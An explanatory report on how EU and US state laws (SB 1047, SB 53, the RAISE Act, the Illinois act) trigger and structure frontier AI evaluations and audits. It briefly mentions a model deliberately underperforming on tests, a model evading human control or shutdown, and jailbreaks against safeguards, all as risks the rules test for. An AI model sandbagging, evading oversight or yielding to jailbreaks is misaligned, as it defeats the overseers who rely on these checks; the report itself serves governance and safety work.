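# Mandatory Evaluations and Independent Audits of Frontier AI Models

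## Evaluations, audits and the compute thresholds that trigger them

Mandatory evaluations and independent audits of frontier AI models are checks that governments impose on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots and software agents. An evaluation tests the model, while an audit examines the company, in particular whether it met its legal duties and followed its published safety procedures. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws of this kind. The EU requires developers to evaluate their models. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it, and Illinois adds a yearly audit by an outside body, starting in 2028. None of these laws lists the tests to run, but they define much more exactly which models they cover, using thresholds measured in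 units of computation.

### Training compute

A developer trains a model by running data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point.

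Legislators want to single out models with dangerous capabilities, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, whereas its training compute can be estimated in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that training compute combines the size of the model and the quantity of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. Because developers plan their compute before training starts, they can know in advance that a model will cross a threshold. The EU therefore expects notice within two weeks of the moment a developer can foresee crossing, even if training is still under way. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability. California's legislators also wanted to spare smaller companies. An analysis of the state's bill for the California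 Legislature describes the companies above its threshold as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The Commission offers two ways to make the estimate. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the share of that peak they reach on average. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and running at half that speed, performs 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 117. The Commission uses the same peak and utilization in one of its examples.

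The other method estimates training compute, C, from the model's size and the amount of training data. For most large language models of the standard "dense" design, in which every parameter is used to process every token (word fragment), C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass, when the training software works out corrections to the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, far below any relevant threshold.

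Both methods are inexact, and the Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have a model slightly above the EU threshold.

The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 private samples of synthetic training data and keeps the best 10, the compute behind all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the compute that trained a larger "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. This last exclusion leaves a gap, because a distilled model can acquire much of its parent's skill with little compute of its own. To address this, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk.

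### The two thresholds and the revenue test

Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text of the AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the category of models with systemic risk. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model falls well short of the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none.

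The American states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, with no comparable exemption. Any general-purpose model trained with more than that is a frontier model. The number goes back to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that bill applied to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, and set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model.

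The later state laws dropped the cost test and handle fine-tuning by addition. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, the first large run, in which the model learns to predict text. It then spends 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever worked. Pre-training alone leaves the model well short of the American line. But the definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all add later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. So the sum is

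6 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

and the model is a frontier model. It became one when the reinforcement learning passed 4 × 10^25. In the EU the same model crossed the line about a sixth of the way through pre-training.

The answer may change if a different company does the second stage. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A firm that uses 5 × 10^25 operations to improve another company's model appears to fall outside that definition, although the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* explains that in the EU, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the original compute, and the firm in this example uses five-sixths.

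State laws use compute to determine which models they cover and revenue to determine how much developers must do. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Only these companies must write and follow a frontier AI framework, and in Illinois only they must undergo the audit. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York adopted the revenue test through an amendment, replacing an earlier definition based on compute. Under these rules, a start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a model as capable as any on the market and not have to undergo an audit. California's legislators wrote in their findings that smaller companies' models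 may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the EU figure dated from 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

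*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems by capability instead of compute, arguing that capability is more closely related to risk. A system counts as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. This definition adjusts automatically as the technology advances, but it is harder to use as a legal trigger than a compute threshold. A company would have to know how its rivals' models perform to tell whether the law applied to it, and it could not know this at the planning stage.

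### Testing, auditing and accrediting

Evaluations, audits and certifications are used to answer different questions, and different people are competent to carry them out. Once a law applies, people tend to use the three terms interchangeably.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a server unaided or guide a person with little training through a step in making a pathogen. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Safeguard testing measures whether the model's protections hold up, such as its trained refusals and the filters that block dangerous answers. A model with a dangerous skill may still be reasonable to release if its safeguards survive a determined attack.

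A compliance audit is closer to an accountant's work than to model testing. Under the Illinois law, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The required contents of that report do not oblige the auditor to test the model.

Accreditation is a decision by a public authority or professional body that an organization is competent and independent enough to test models or audit companies. California's SB 813, with its independent verification organizations, is an example.

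The terms used in this field do not have settled meanings. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures the properties of AI systems or of the organizations that run them, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. Their "frontier AI auditing" combines the two and covers both testing systems and examining company practices. This is a much larger undertaking than the audit Illinois requires, so a statement that a company "has passed an audit" is unclear unless it specifies which kind.

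A developer can pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. In a hypothetical case, a large developer's framework treats a model as a biological danger only if it enables a complete novice to produce a pathogen with no other help. The law allows this because it lets developers set their own thresholds. The company runs the test, the novices fail, and it publishes its summaries on time and releases the model. The auditor finds substantial compliance. But the model gives trained biologists the few pieces of advice they were missing, a risk that the framework never mentioned and nobody tested. The law offers some protection by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that chose a poor threshold in good faith has a good defence against that charge.

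An auditor would report material deviations at a second developer if the company took three months to publish a revised framework, when the law allows 30 days, and could not show that anyone senior was responsible for carrying the framework out. The auditor would report them even if the developer's model had no skill that could contribute to a catastrophe.

### From the statute to the regulator

Evaluations and audits sit within a longer chain, and a different party acts at each link.

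| Link | California and New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | SB 53; RAISE Act | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | AI Act |
| Detailed commitments | The developer writes a frontier AI framework | The developer writes a frontier AI framework | The provider signs the voluntary Code of Practice or shows compliance by other means |
| Tests | The developer chooses them | The developer chooses them | The provider chooses them, within the Code if it has signed |
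| Outside assessor | Not mandatory; the developer discloses any use of one | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | External evaluators, in the circumstances the Code sets out |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services in California; an office of the Department of Financial Services in New York | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | European Commission, through its AI Office |

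In each of the three states, the attorney general can seek penalties in court. The maximum in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The second link matters most in the American version. The legislature tells the developer to describe how it will define and assess dangerous capabilities, and the developer decides what that framework contains. The later links all rely on it. The tests follow the framework, the auditor compares the company's conduct with the framework and the statute, and the state agency receives the results. If the framework is weak, the outcome will be weak even if every later link works properly.

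In Europe, the Code gives providers a common text to work from, and the regulator has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### Why outsiders check

In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own model or conduct. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a stake in the product and is typically a customer, such as a bank that tests a model before building a service on it. In a third-party assessment, the examiner has no stake in the result, though the developer can still pay for the work. In Illinois, the developer hires and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the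 findings.

Most testing of frontier models is first-party because the developer has the model, the training records and the people who understand them. The developer also has the most to lose from a bad result. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on developers' safety teams, who may have to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. California's legislators recorded a related complaint when they passed SB 53, that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

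Outside assessors are freer than insiders to report what they find, but they often see only the public product, which leaves out much of what matters. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. It may also have sound reasons to withhold details of how it tests models for biological weapons risks. An outside check is therefore most useful when the assessor is independent and has access to private information. Brundage and colleagues find that even the best current assessments lack this combination.

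There is some evidence that outside testing catches safety problems. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test models before release, have found problems that developers then fixed before launch. Those developers cooperated, so these cases are weak evidence of what an assessor would find at a company that did not want to be examined.

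Independence also does not improve a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise among the benefits of outside assessors, but warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. The Commission expects external evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first and plans to allow for this when it enforces the Act.

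## Finding out what American state law requires

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so American developers have to read state statutes to learn what they must test and whether they must let an outsider check. The statutes of California, New York and Illinois share much of their wording, which makes their differences easy to miss. The biggest difference is that, of the three states, only Illinois has enacted a requirement that an independent auditor examine frontier developers every year, which it did in 2026. Legislators in California and New York also proposed annual independent audits, but California's governor vetoed the bill that contained the proposal, and New York's legislators removed it from theirs.

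### SB 1047, the vetoed California bill

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which passed both houses in August 2024, would have imposed heavier duties than any state law since. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before they began training a model above its compute and cost thresholds. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The testing also had to account for changes other people might later make to the model, such as fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards.

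The bill required the developer to assess the model itself before release and to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill let the developer choose the tests, but a careless choice would have carried a legal risk. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care could have weighed the rigor of its evaluations and compared its protocol with those of companies that had comparably powerful models. A state agency would also have issued yearly guidance on preventing critical harms.

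Under the final bill, the audits were to begin on 1 January 2026, two years earlier than under amendments that a California State Assembly committee had proposed. Each developer would have hired an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the section of the bill that contained all the duties above. That section banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, so an auditor could hardly have avoided asking whether the model was dangerous. The state's Government Operations Agency had until January 2027 to write binding rules for the audits, and in the first year auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow. Auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly could have faced civil penalties.

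The bill capped a developer's fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $200 million, the caps would have been $20 million and $60 million. These fines applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that merely skipped its audit would mainly have risked a court order and legal costs.

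Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected on 29 September 2024 that the bill's threshold, based on cost and computation, covered only the largest models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to rest on empirical analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, but he did not mention the bill's audit requirement.

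The point about smaller models is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it would support a broader law as much as a veto. The point about deployment is weaker for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can get it from an ordinary chatbot, and the developer decides what that chatbot will do.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a law that kept the 10^26 threshold and still made no distinction between high-risk and ordinary uses, but left out the audit, the duty to test and the ban on unsafe releases. The reasons he gave in 2024 therefore do little to explain why California dropped the audit.

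### SB 53, the California law now in force

SB 53, also by Wiener, became the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must describe in its frontier AI framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the measures it takes when a model reaches them, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally.

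One of the ten is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The statute sets no minimum for third-party involvement, so a developer that relies entirely on its own staff can apparently comply by describing that approach, although a court might read the clause more strictly. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent, if any, to which outside evaluators took part.

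Once a large frontier developer adopts a framework, it must follow it or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer commits to having an outside firm run its biological tests for four weeks before every release, and another commits to involving third parties "where appropriate". If both allow three weeks for outside testing, the first has broken the law and the second almost certainly has not. Publication discourages this to some extent, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare frameworks. A developer that rewrites its framework must publish the new version with a justification, but the law does not allow anyone to reject the justification as inadequate.

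SB 53 also dropped the requirement for a replicable test record. Developers must summarize their assessments, but they have no general duty to preserve enough detail for someone else to repeat them. To find violations, the attorney general can use the published documents, incident reports, confidential summaries of internal risks, and reports from employees. The law protects employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a violation or a serious danger. SB 1047 would have required an audit, but California now depends largely on employees who are willing to come forward. Its legislators have considered who is fit to audit AI companies separately, in SB 813 and in AB 1405, a bill on enrolling AI auditors.

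The developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, and decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. By default, it sends the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, but it can propose a different schedule.

### The audit that New York removed

Press coverage is an unreliable guide to whether New York requires audits. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the duties in the bill that legislators sent to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025. That bill did not require them, although an earlier version had.

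Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in the Senate on 27 March 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a large developer to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of its compliance. The duty began when the law took effect or 90 days after the developer first qualified as large, whichever was later. Much of the wording followed SB 1047. Any breach of the section, including a missed audit, could bring a penalty of up to 5% of the developer's total compute cost for a first violation and up to 15% for later ones.

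Legislators then amended the bill twice. Both houses had approved the result by 12 June 2025, the passage date given in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). The New York State Senate's text of that version has no audit clause, so the legislature removed the clause itself between 27 March and 12 June 2025, before Hochul made her changes.

The June version was still stricter than California's law in other respects. Developers had to describe their testing procedure in detail, including how they would check whether a model could evade control or become more dangerous after modification. While the model was in use and for five years afterward, they had to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be replicated. They could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fixed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million replaced the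 percentages. These equal the old maximums for a company that had spent $200 million on training its frontier models.

Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, but it never took effect. On 27 March 2026 she signed a chapter amendment, a follow-up act that changes a recently signed statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes this as the final version of the law. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that applies from 1 January 2027. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), the changes brought the law closer to California's, narrowed the group of developers it covers and reduced the penalties. Many summaries of the RAISE Act describe the repealed text, so anyone checking a duty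 in New York should read the new article.

The final law leaves the choice of tests and outside evaluators to the developer, much as SB 53 does. New York has gone further than California in setting up a regulator. Large frontier developers must give a new office in the Department of Financial Services a disclosure statement covering their ownership and contacts, and they share the office's costs. Pozza and colleagues note that the office can make rules. New York's requirements could therefore become more specific without new legislation. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* puts the fine for a missing or false disclosure statement at $1,000 a day.

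### The Illinois audit

Illinois took up the idea a year after New York dropped it. According to LegiScan's record of the bill, *IL SB0315*, the Senate adopted four amendments and passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026. The House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later without amending it, and it became law on 6 July. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers third-party audits the law's most notable addition to what California and New York require.

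From 1 January 2027, the law requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, and a large one must also file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's administrative costs. The duties to have a frontier AI framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028. If a developer first qualifies as large after that date, its audit duty begins 90 days later.

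The Illinois General Assembly wrote that a large frontier developer must "annually retain" a third-party auditor, but it did not specify what period each audit must cover or when the auditor must finish. The developer has to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, so the public may not see the first reports until well into 2028 or later.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, and also assesses the developer's internal controls. These are the company's arrangements for making sure its staff carry out the framework, including whether it has given named senior people the authority to enforce it. The audit does not directly cover the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents or whistleblower protections, which are in other sections. An auditor may still find failures there, because the framework must describe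 how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

A developer can pass this audit with a dangerous model because the Illinois section contains neither SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases nor a general duty of reasonable care. The auditor can recommend better procedures only when explaining a material deviation.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' rules for auditing financial statements. They cover steps such as planning an audit, gathering enough evidence and forming an opinion, and much of that also applies to checking whether a company followed its procedures. They do not explain how to judge whether a company has competently tested a model's hacking skill. The Act does not define the phrase or appoint anyone to write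 standards for AI audits, a gap that SB 1047 would have filled with state regulations. One auditor might read the company's documents and interview its staff, while another repeats a sample of its tests, and both could plausibly claim to have met the standard.

The developer can set security conditions on the auditor's access and redact sensitive material from the published report.

The attorney general can seek the Act's fines from a large developer that fails to have an audit, breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a false statement. An unfavorable audit report gives the attorney general evidence of a violation but is not itself a violation. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. If a thorough audit cost several million dollars, skipping it once would be cheaper than doing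 it, leaving aside the publicity of a lawsuit.

Illinois will also let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own requirements, if the state's emergency management agency has designated that federal standard. The standard must require incident reporting at least as strict as the state's, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits of large developers' risk assessments and incident reporting. These audits are broader in one respect than the state's own, which do not directly examine incident reporting. A developer that chooses this option and fails to meet the federal standard violates the Illinois Act.

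California has a similar provision but does not require the federal law to include audits. If Congress passed a transparency law without an audit requirement, a developer might be able to rely on that law in California and still need an auditor for Illinois, unless Congress expressly overrode state law.

### One developer under four laws

The table shows how the four laws apply to a large developer. The New York entries refer to the final version of the RAISE Act.

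| Law | Trigger | Testing duty | Audit duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training cost | Test for unreasonable risk of critical harm; keep replicable records | Yearly from 1 January 2026 | 10% of compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger |
| SB 53, California (in force since 1 January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk; no test specified | None | $1 million per violation |
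| RAISE Act, New York (in force from 1 January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Largely the same as SB 53 | None; removed by June 2025 | Below the $10 million and $30 million of the June 2025 bill; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois (in force from 1 January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with the framework due from 1 January 2028 | Yearly from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |

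A hypothetical developer trains a single model in 2027 with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $200 million, and has $600 million in revenue that year. On 1 January 2028 it is a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois. It must have a published framework, and it must summarize its risk assessments when it releases the model. It must also file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and contribute to the regulators' costs. California and New York let it decide whether any outsider tests the model, but Illinois requires it to hire an auditor.

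The company will probably write one framework for all three states, since their requirements are so similar. The Illinois auditor will then, in effect, also be checking the promises the company made to California and New York. Suppose the auditor reports that the company released its model without a cybersecurity test promised in the framework. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and California's attorney general can read the same published report and seek up to $1 million under SB 53 for breach of that framework. DLA Piper also points out that disclosures under one state's law can have effects across the country because anyone can read them.

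Under SB 1047, the company would also have had to test the model for unreasonable risk, keep records that others could use to repeat the tests, and hold the model back if the risk was too high.

Now suppose the same company had revenue of only $400 million in 2027. SB 1047 would have treated it the same way, because the bill had no revenue test. So would the first New York bill, which covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Under the laws as enacted, the company is still a frontier developer but not a large one, so it only has to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, the clauses that set the fines apply only to large frontier developers, so this company could ignore these duties without facing those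 fines.

The developer's legal position could change even if its model did not. The $500 million test includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. If a parent company with $150 million in revenue of its own bought a controlling stake, their combined revenue would be $550 million and the developer would count as a large frontier developer. A minority investor's revenue counts only if its stake gives it control. If instead the developer's own revenue passed $500 million during 2028, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, and the Illinois audit duty would apply 90 days later, on 1 April.

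## Finding out what European Union law requires

Unlike the American state laws, the EU's AI Act puts the duty to test in the statute itself. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them to a standard that rises as testing methods improve. The Act covers this duty only briefly, and most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice. To work out what a provider must do, a reader has to consult both texts and check whether the provider signed the Code.

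### Article 55 and the state of the art

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

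artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the wording of the first duty. Providers must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation has to include adversarial testing aimed at finding and reducing systemic risks, and the provider must document that testing. A company that attacked its own model for a month and kept no records would be in breach even if the model turned out to be safe.

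The article does not specify which tests to run, what score counts as passing, or who should do the testing. Recital 114, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the Act, mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so a provider could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

The Act does not define "state of the art" either. European regulators often borrow a definition from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary for people who write technical standards. The guide defines it as the level of technical capability reached at a given time, as shown by the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. On that reading, a method counts only once experts have broadly accepted it, which excludes very recent experimental work.

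The Code sets a more demanding standard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best available at a given time. A signatory that copies its competitors therefore reaches best practice but may still fall short of the state of the art.

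Both definitions depend on what people in the field are doing, so the duty changes without an amendment to the law. Suppose most providers test a model's hacking skill with a fixed set of questions. A research group then shows that a model with software tools and several attempts can do things that testing with the questions had not shown. The new method is now at the forefront, and once other providers adopt it, it becomes best practice. The testing of a provider that still uses only the questions no longer meets the standard.

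This saves legislators from writing a list of tests that would be out of date within a year or two. But a provider cannot be sure its tests are good enough until the AI Office, or eventually a court, has judged them. The Code allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories are also meant to keep track of why they chose a method, so those justifications are a good first thing for an assessor to request.

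Embedded evaluation may be the next method to change the standard. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on the state of the art in embedded evaluation. If the experts conclude that it is the best way to assess some risks, the AI Office could start to expect it from signatories without changing the Code's text.

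Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols", but few standards exist for these models. A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows it is legally presumed to have complied with the duties it covers. No harmonised standard yet covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and that work has run late. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, described a proposal to postpone the high-risk rules until standards were ready. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

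Until a harmonised standard is published, Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code to show that they comply. The Code gives them less protection than a standard would. Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### The Code's procedure, step by step

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, the European counterpart of the American frontier AI framework. This document describes how the company will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. The company must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. During development the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount. It must complete a full assessment before release and again after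 certain later changes.

The full assessment begins with identifying the model's systemic risks. Four are always on the list:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or powerful decision-makers

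The signatory must also look for other risks, such as those to critical infrastructure or democratic processes, and write scenarios for how each harm could occur. The fixed list makes some omissions harder to justify. For example, a developer that tested only whether complete novices could make a pathogen would have trouble defending that choice, because the Code's description of the weapons risk also covers a significant increase in the harm that attackers could achieve.

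The company then analyzes each risk. It gathers what is already known from research, past incidents and experts, and uses it to design its evaluations. It then works out how the model could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be as loose as "moderate" or as exact as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros.

Evaluation results must be accurate in the test setting, be a reasonable guide to how the model will behave outside it, and be reproducible by other researchers. The company must also include open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted. It must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in its scenarios could, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Where a decision to release depends on safeguards, the company must try to break them, for example with jailbreaks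 (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most of these evaluations.

The company then compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. For each of the four listed risks, the framework must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

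In a hypothetical case, a company decides that a model reaches its second cyber tier when it can break into half of 20 simulated company networks. The model breaks into only eight, or 40%. But the company has found from its records that earlier tests underestimated similar models by about 15 percentage points, because users later found better ways to prompt them. Adding this margin gives 55%, so the company should treat the model as having reached the second tier and put in place the protections promised for that tier.

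Finally, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add protections and repeat the assessment, and where necessary restrict the model, delay its release or withdraw it. The commitment also covers further development and use of the model, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for internal use.

This resembles the ban on unsafe releases in California's vetoed SB 1047, except that under the Code the signatory decides what counts as acceptable. A company could set its tiers so high that its models rarely reach them. But it must persuade the AI Office that its criteria keep the risk acceptable, which no American developer has to do for a state agency. How well this step works therefore depends on how closely the AI Office reads the justification and whether it is willing to reject one.

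### When outsiders must test the model

By default, the Code requires a signatory to test its model for each systemic risk and also to have qualified, independent external evaluators do so. The Code has two exceptions, and a signatory that uses one must justify this in its Model Report.

The first exception is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, and all of the following must hold:

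- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

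Suppose a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of its flagship model. The small model scores 41 on a biology benchmark, compared with the flagship's 58. But it scores 67 on a hacking benchmark, compared with the flagship's 60, because the company trained it heavily on code. If the other conditions hold, the company can skip outside testing for biological weapons risk. It still needs an outside evaluator for cyberattack risk unless it can show that the seven-point gain does not matter.

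A reference model must either have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The company must also know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Under these rules, a company can compare a new model with an old one that no outsider ever tested. The exception mainly helps companies releasing smaller models and routine updates. It does little for a new flagship, since a model more capable than its predecessors will usually also score higher on the relevant benchmarks.

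The second exception applies when a signatory looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The search must start early, and Samwald and colleagues give the example of a public call lasting 20 business days. A signatory that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which in principle makes the risk harder to accept.

A 20-day call followed by 20 business days of testing takes about eight weeks, not counting contracts, security checks or fixing problems. A company that begins its search a month before launch has probably started too late to rely on the exception. A company that starts early may still fail to find an evaluator, because the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models independently is very thin, according to Christoph. If several providers release models in the same month, some may honestly report that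 nobody was available.

Once a model is on the market, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similar-safety exception applies.

All this binds companies that signed the Code, but it is less clear what Article 55 requires of companies that did not. In *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, the European Commission's AI Office called external evaluators a key element of assessing and reducing systemic risk and cited Article 55(1)(b) as the basis for their involvement. That provision requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not mention external evaluators. The AI Office may well ask a company that did not sign why it used none. The company could cite the words "as appropriate"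 in recital 114, and no court has yet settled the question.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

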